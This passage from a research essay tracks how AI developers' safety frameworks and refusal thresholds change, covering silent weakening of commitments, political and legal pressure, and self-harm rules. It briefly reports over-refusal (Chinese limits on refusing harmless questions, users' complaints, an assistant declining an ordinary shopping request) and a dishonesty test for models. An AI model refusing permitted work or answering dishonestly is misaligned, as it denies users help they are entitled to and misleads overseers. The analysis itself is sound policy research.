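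If he is right about the cause, Google changed what users saw for more than two years, though he detected no change in the wording of the platforms' moderation policies. The effect may have lasted because Google could remove an app at any time, which kept the platforms under pressure.

The Gettr result is more convincing than the one for Truth Social. Google rejected Truth Social's app in August 2022, the *New York Times* reported the rejection, and the company was trying to complete a merger, so it had other reasons to clean up its content. McRae infers moderation from the fall in threatening posts, without observing deletions. He sampled only users who were active both before and after the change, which leaves out anyone the platforms banned at the start and may make the estimate too low.

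### Refusals measured against a changed policy

AI companies can have the same problem as Meta when they report how often their assistants break the rules. Suppose a company tests its assistant on 100 requests that its policy forbids, and the assistant answers 10 of them, a failure rate of 10%. The company then permits 40 of the 100 and retrains the assistant, which now answers all 40, plus 6 of the 60 that are still forbidden. The reported failure rate is still 10%, but the assistant now answers 46 of the 100 requests instead of 10.

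A refusal rate avoids this error if the tester reuses the same requests and counts every refusal, regardless of the current policy. Outside auditors can do this. Whether a refusal was a mistake still depends on a rule, so a company that changes its policy should score the same answers under the old and new policies and publish both results.

Platforms could also measure prevalence under both their old and new definitions, and automated labelling would make this cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that draws a daily sample of views and has a language model label it according to a written policy prompt. A platform that kept last year's prompt could run both versions on the same sample and report how much of a change in prevalence came from the new definition. Meta said in March 2026 that it would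 start using AI to measure prevalence. Unless it also has the AI relabel old samples, its figures from before and after the switch will be hard to compare, even where the rules stay the same.

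## Comparing versions of AI safety frameworks

Outsiders can't test a release threshold by querying a model, so they have to compare successive versions of the developer's safety framework to see whether the threshold has moved. In the most systematic comparison, Zhu found that companies weakened existing commitments far more often than they strengthened them. The companies' own accounts of the revisions were too incomplete for readers to identify most of the changes.

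### How Zhu counts changes

Twelve developers have published a safety framework, and seven of them had released at least two labelled versions by the time Zhu collected the texts. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. Both a promise to pause training and a remark that the company may consult outside experts count.

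Zhu looked for each of the older version's commitments in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For example, in February 2026 Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve months.

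Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was "announced" if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the company named the commitment, or a recognisable class of commitments, without giving the direction, and "silent" otherwise. Microsoft's changelog had an entry about "adjusting the update cadence", but readers couldn't tell from it that the discussions would become less frequent, so Zhu coded that change as partially announced.

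The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not. Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced.

- Strict rate: (118 + 134) / 392 = 0.64
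- Lenient rate: 118 / 392 = 0.30

The other four revisions were all by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of any of them.

Both rates depend on how finely a document is divided. If a company changes three commitments in one section and announces only one of the changes, two-thirds of the changes are silent, but readers know that the section has changed. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

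### Which way the commitments moved

In this table, "weakened" includes commitments that the company removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. The last column uses the strict rate.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent or partially announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
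| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025-2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

Of the material changes to existing commitments, 230, or about 75%, weakened them. Leaving out any one company gives a share between 67% and 78%, so no single company is responsible for the result. Zhu's rules count a change as a weakening even if it also strengthens the commitment in another respect. Without these 54 mixed changes, the share is still 70%.

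The 75% figure excludes 173 additions. When these are included, about 48% of all material changes are weakenings, 16% are strengthenings and 36% are additions. Meta made 57 of the additions, and without Meta, weakenings are about 55% of the total. Whether the frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much the additions matter. Counting changes gives every commitment equal weight, but a new duty to publish a report may not make up for the loss of a promise to pause.

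One of Zhu's coding rules may also bias the result towards weakening. Zhu treats a plain description of current practice ("we test every model") as the firmest kind of commitment, so later rewording can make it less firm but not firmer. The rule affects only one of the six criteria for a material change, so it is unlikely to explain a ratio of three to one.

### Which changes companies announce

On the strict reading, 70% of weakening changes were silent, compared with 52% of strengthening changes. Zhu concludes that this gap fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, which does not predict which kind of change would be silent more often. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes.

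The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but when they did mention a change, they tended to be vaguer about weakenings. This supports decoupling less strongly than the headline figures do, because a person summarising dozens of edits by theme may write vaguely without wanting to conceal anything.

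The evidence is strongest for Google DeepMind, which did not fully announce any of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions. In the later revision, it fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, but some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. In Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, but there were only four strengthenings.

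### Coding by language models

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. The same model repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined every row on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. This second review lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate depends heavily on where the coder draws the line between a vague mention and none.

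Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Their agreement with Zhu on the direction of changes was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The finding that companies mostly weakened their commitments is therefore more reliable than the finding about how openly they did so.

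Zhu was the only human who coded the texts, and also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. Claude showed no obvious sign of favouring Anthropic, the company that made it, since Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, more than any other company's. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

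### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The new version allowed it to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

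OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would then prevent less harm. The framework lets it make the adjustment only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Critics thought the clause would still encourage companies to lower their standards together. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions.

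The clause is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about competition, because it makes a rival's behaviour a reason to change the rules. But it doesn't show that OpenAI had already lowered any safeguard for that reason. OpenAI announced this weakening by listing the clause in its changelog.

OpenAI's twelve-item changelog omitted other changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose) and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu's comparison supports him on this point. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that a model derived from one below the "high" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI also replaced a commitment to "enable external research and government access" with a discretionary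 clause on outside evaluation.

The same revision removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to swing elections, from the risks that OpenAI tests for before release. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that helps people detect manipulated content, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher outside the company defended the change, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. This technical reason for moving the threshold would apply even without competition.

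### DeepMind and xAI drop their numbers

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model would need extra protection. In version 2.0, a model reached one of these levels if people could use it, or had used it, to accelerate AI progress substantially ("e.g. 2x") from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, removed the "2x" example and replaced the dates with "historical rates".

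Suppose AI progress averaged 100 units a year from 2020 to 2024 and a new model raises it to 180. The old wording gave a doubling of that rate, here 200, as an example, so someone could argue that 180 falls short. The new wording lets DeepMind choose both the baseline and what counts as "substantially". Because the doubling was only an example, losing the fixed baseline may matter more than losing the number.

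DeepMind also deleted the words "can or", so a model that can accelerate progress now reaches this level only once it "has been used" to do so. DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". This one is narrower, and so sharper in one sense, but it is harder for an outsider to apply.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also include the lost number among their examples in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. They also compared versions of DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks and concluded that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from a retreat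 unless companies provide a changelog and reasons.

DeepMind's version 3.0 also weakened other provisions in similar ways. It replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and it now said that DeepMind "may", rather than "will", update safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough. In April 2026, version 3.1 partly reversed the trend, strengthening more provisions than it weakened.

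xAI made similar changes with even less explanation. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its framework had also set a numerical limit on dishonesty, under which a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a lenient limit, but anyone who ran the test could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with general "risk acceptance criteria". Since xAI published no reasons, there is nothing to show whether competition, politics or a technical problem with the test lay behind the change.

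### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic began to soften this commitment a year later in version 2.0, which said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, which described the update as maintaining the commitment. The policy still required a pause in training in one case, when a new model matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place.

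Anthropic seems to have loosened some rules in version 2.0 because of what it learned from experience. It reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late under its three-month schedule, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter schedule had forced its staff to prioritize frequency over quality. The new rule was easier to keep, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse and gave a reason unrelated to competitors.

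Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to hold such models back regardless of what other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

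Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy still promises a delay in two situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
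- If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when pausing would most hurt a developer's competitive position. Anthropic acknowledged that a situation where one developer pauses while others continue had "not yet arisen". It therefore changed the text before it had to choose between a damaging pause and openly breaking its commitment, as the theory of commitment problems predicts.

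Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason more bluntly. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, he said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

The change divided people who follow AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied to objections like this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If he is right, Anthropic technically followed its policy, but the original promise was weaker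 than many people thought.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, takes a position between them. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern is reasonable, because Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and eleven others followed.

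### Competition, politics and imitation

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the changes to rules about rivals. Anthropic gave it as the reason, and OpenAI wrote it into its framework. DeepMind's version 3.0 also allows the company to consider its risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. There is no comparable evidence that competition led DeepMind to delete the doubling from its definition.

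The three companies made these changes within ten months, in April 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. They may have imitated one another or responded separately to the same competitive pressure, and the dates alone don't show which. Each company's promise now depends partly on what the others do. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, DeepMind may judge its own added risk to be small, and Anthropic may have no duty to wait. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

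The evidence that politicians pushed for these revisions is much weaker. In version 3.0, Anthropic cites the lack of rules that bind all developers, and it recommends that outside bodies, probably through national regulation, decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. On this account, the lack of government regulation influenced the revisions more than pressure from politicians did.

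### Changes in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic wrote that rules about releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with rules about the speed of research. It planned to add a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

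On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

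Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it was taking steps close to a unilateral pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic's practice had become stricter than its written framework required, the opposite of what decoupling predicts. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a written commitment, because Anthropic can end the delay without revising its framework. Amodei still considered a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

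Amodei described the delay as proactive and said that no safety or security incident had caused it, but Anthropic was also under outside pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

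### Redlines and changelogs

The simplest remedy for silent changes is a redline, a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. No other developer in Zhu's study has published any. Anthropic's account of the version 3.0 revision ran to about 14,000 words, yet 27 of the 86 material changes were silent even on the lenient reading. One of those 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

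In a separate exercise, Zhu traced the next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, to test what a redline adds to written summaries. Anthropic materially changed five of the 61 commitments, weakening four and adding one. The redline marked all five changes, but someone who read only the two written summaries would have missed or misunderstood two. Anthropic described the two main edits on its policy updates page (2026) as clarifications that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy".

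One of those edits concerned how much AI must speed up AI research before stronger precautions are required. Version 3.0 had set this threshold at two years of past progress compressed into one. Some readers had taken this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, but Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities. That is probably harder to reach, since progress also depends on computing power.

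A redline's weakness is that it marks a corrected comma the same way as a removed commitment. Zhu proposes that companies also list each material change and its direction. California and the European Union require companies to explain revisions, but not in that much detail. More detailed lists seem to help. Across the eight revisions with an account of the changes, companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates (a correlation of -0.58). The length of the account was more weakly correlated with those rates (-0.24). Both figures are rough because they rest on only eight revisions.

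The lists of changes in Anthropic's recent documents vary widely in usefulness. The company described version 3.3 of its policy as revising the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which doesn't indicate whether the threshold went up or down, though readers could find out from the redline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the safety goals the company has completed or changed, with the original wording and target date of each.

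Readers can check a changelog only if they can still get the old text. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which was written partly to meet legal requirements, covers four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. The company had withdrawn the first three from its website by the time Zhu looked for them. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

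## Cases of political and government pressure on AI assistants

Competition explains the changes to safety frameworks better than politics does. Politicians have taken more interest in what assistants say to users, and in what governments are allowed to do with assistants, than in those frameworks. Since 2023 their pressure has ranged from criticism that a company could ignore to a binding legal duty.

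### OpenAI's turn to intellectual freedom

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec, first released in May 2024. Under the new version, models should never refuse a request unless the document's rules require it, and should not avoid topics in ways that might "shut out some viewpoints from public life". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first raising the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", so long as the model causes no significant harm.

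The same week, OpenAI removed orange boxes in ChatGPT that warned users when a conversation might break its rules. It told the news site TechCrunch that this had no effect on the model's answers. The removal alone doesn't show that the harm threshold had moved.

Conservatives had been complaining about ChatGPT for two years. Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor whom Donald Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, accused it of political bias. The revision came three weeks after Trump took office and five weeks after Meta loosened its hate-speech rules. OpenAI denied trying to please the new administration and told TechCrunch that it had long believed in giving users more control.

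In its announcement, OpenAI credited "external feedback" and its own research, and did not mention politics. About 1,000 people had reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, and the company said their early responses had led to some of the changes. But the Model Spec also listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its three main goals. That goal gives the company a reason to respond to hostile officials, but also to lawsuits and bad press.

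The evidence that politics caused OpenAI's revision is circumstantial. OpenAI does better than Meta on the test EFF applied to Meta, which is whether a company loosens its restrictions uniformly. OpenAI's new wording covered tobacco, insider trading and shoplifting as well as politics. It kept the ban on slurs and demeaning content about protected groups, without the exceptions Meta had made for gender and sexual orientation. It also barred the assistant from political persuasion aimed at a particular person or demographic group, such as a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, but allowed general speeches for a candidate. Political pressure probably affected the revision's timing and language more than its content.

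OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system had in May 2024. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to "policy updates", but gave no separate figures. As with Meta's prevalence figures, it is therefore hard to tell better behaviour from changed rules. OpenAI also said it would stop announcing every update in a blog post, but it put the source text in a public repository, where outsiders can compare versions line by line.

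### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

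The order's idea of neutrality is disputed, because the only ideology it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion. Its legal requirements are milder than its title suggests. Suppliers can meet much of the second condition by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, and the order does not set rules for what private users' assistants refuse. It could still affect those assistants indirectly, because adjusting the model that everybody uses is cheaper than building a separate one for the government.

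Two developers published measurements of political bias that autumn. In October, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors on a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics. In November, Anthropic gave several models pairs of requests that took opposite political sides, and checked whether the answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

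Neither company presented its test as a response to the order, although a supplier could use such results to show compliance. The results are poor evidence that the order changed any model. GPT-5 came out only two weeks after Trump signed it, too soon for the order to have shaped much of the training. Both tests mainly measure slant, and an assistant can become more balanced without answering any request it used to refuse.

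### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is much more fully documented. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied them with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the public one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of stopping it.

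For a long time the bans caused no trouble. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was also willing to loosen a threshold for a government customer. When the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the company worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission.

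In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument could stop applying as models improve, but the second would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

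On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

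The causal link between the government's demand and its penalty is stronger here than in any of the platform cases. Hegseth stated the demand, set a deadline, named the punishment and then imposed it. The two sides dispute whether he punished Anthropic for keeping the bans or for defending them in public.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

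| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2-1 |
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law for military systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
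| Cause of the designation | In large part, Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. In an internal memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin thought this conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

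The appeals court saw no such link to speech. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the Department was running it. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department could not use systems "trapped in amber".

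That accurately describes how an assistant's threshold can change, but it applies to every developer. Two of the judges had made a similarly broad point at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

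Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, it will weaken the bargaining position of any developer that wants to limit military use of its models, even one that never criticises the government.

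On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but the other designation does not.

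### What the refusal cost and achieved

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50-100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These forecasts came from a party to the case, and Lin's preliminary order of 26 March suspended most of the penalties before they could take full effect. Anthropic still suffered some damage. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime.

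In the month it refused Hegseth's terms and kept its bans, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. Keeping the bans meant turning down one powerful customer, while keeping the pledge might have meant falling behind rivals in developing models. The bans were also short and public, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had abandoned them. Anthropic told the court that abandoning them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left.

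But a developer that keeps its threshold in such a dispute may not prevent the use it objects to, because it can limit only the use of its own models. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

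### China's legal duty

In China, the state sets much of the harm threshold for AI assistants. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Their models may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

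A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for this duty in February 2024. A company must assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also assemble at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't comply by having its assistant refuse every question about China.

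Chinese regulators have limited both how often assistants answer harmful questions and how often they refuse harmless ones, while American companies mostly set these limits themselves. There is little doubt that the rules affect refusals in general, although a cautious company may refuse more than the law requires. DeepSeek's assistant, for example, declines many questions about Chinese politics. The threshold will probably be very stable for as long as the government wants it, since neither users nor rivals can pressure companies into lowering it, but it could shift suddenly if government policy changed.

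The duty applies to services for the public in China, not to every copy of a Chinese model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can retrain it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model and released a version meant to answer the questions the original avoided.

### Rules or judgment

Pressure may work differently on guidance that relies more on judgment, such as OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec of October 2026. The document now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style but kept firm boundaries that no user can override. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that more capable models need judgment for situations that their instructions don't cover.

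In February 2025 OpenAI argued for specific instructions. It accepted that a model could in theory work out some answers from general principles, but considered this "impractical" and thought it would make the model less predictable. Better models may justify OpenAI's later change of view, and no evidence has emerged that politicians asked for it.

Guidance based on values is harder for an outside critic to target than a specific rule. A politician can demand that a company delete a ban on a named use, as Hegseth did, but can less easily demand that it delete "care". Changing one sentence may also have little effect on a model that has learned the reasons behind its behaviour. But the company can change how much weight the model gives to each value without editing the text. Suppose a new model answers 140 of 200 borderline political requests, where the old one answered 90. A reader might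 find that 30 of the additional answers break a detailed rule, but OpenAI could defend either number under a general instruction to minimise harm and respect human agency.

Relying on an assistant's judgment instead of specific rules probably makes the written policy more stable, but it also makes the assistant's behaviour easier to change unnoticed. Meta easily changed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, but the rules were specific enough that reporters could list the deletions within hours. Anthropic's two bans were just as specific, so they were an obvious target, but it was also clear that the company had kept them. OpenAI's document still has specific rules for the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons. The thresholds it leaves to judgment are the most exposed to quiet pressure, and they cover many of the requests that politicians argue about.

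## Cases of pressure from deaths, lawsuits and users

Bereaved families have less power over an AI company than a government does, but they can sue it, and reporters cover their cases. An individual user has even less power, but the company loses money if enough users leave. Both groups have pressured OpenAI, mostly in opposite directions. Families want ChatGPT to be more careful with people in danger, while many users complain that it refuses too much.

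### Four versions of the self-harm rule

OpenAI has published or leaked enough text to trace one threshold over more than three years: what ChatGPT should do when a user brings up suicide. The oldest wording comes from ChatGPT training guidelines dated July 2022, which Fortune (2023) reported on the following February. The relevant passage also appears in the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The later wording comes from the Model Spec.

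| Version | Self-harm content | A user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | Not covered in the passage on refusals |
| 8 May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | The same ban, with an example of refusing to describe suicide methods | "should never change or quit the conversation" |
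| 27 October 2025 | The same ban, extended to indirect signs of danger | "should never change or quit the conversation" |

The middle column covers what the assistant may provide, and that rule stayed strict throughout. The right-hand column covers whether the assistant keeps talking with the user, which OpenAI explicitly wanted from 2024. The assistant can follow both instructions. In OpenAI's February 2025 example, it declines to describe methods, gives a crisis line number and offers to keep listening. OpenAI marked a reply that changes the subject as a violation.

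In the October 2025 version, OpenAI extended the same caution to cases where the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user never mentions suicide. In one example, the assistant declines to answer an ordinary shopping question because the user's circumstances make it alarming. OpenAI also added guidance on delusions and mania, and a section, absent from the February text, that forbids the assistant from undermining a user's relationships with other people.

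### The claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*

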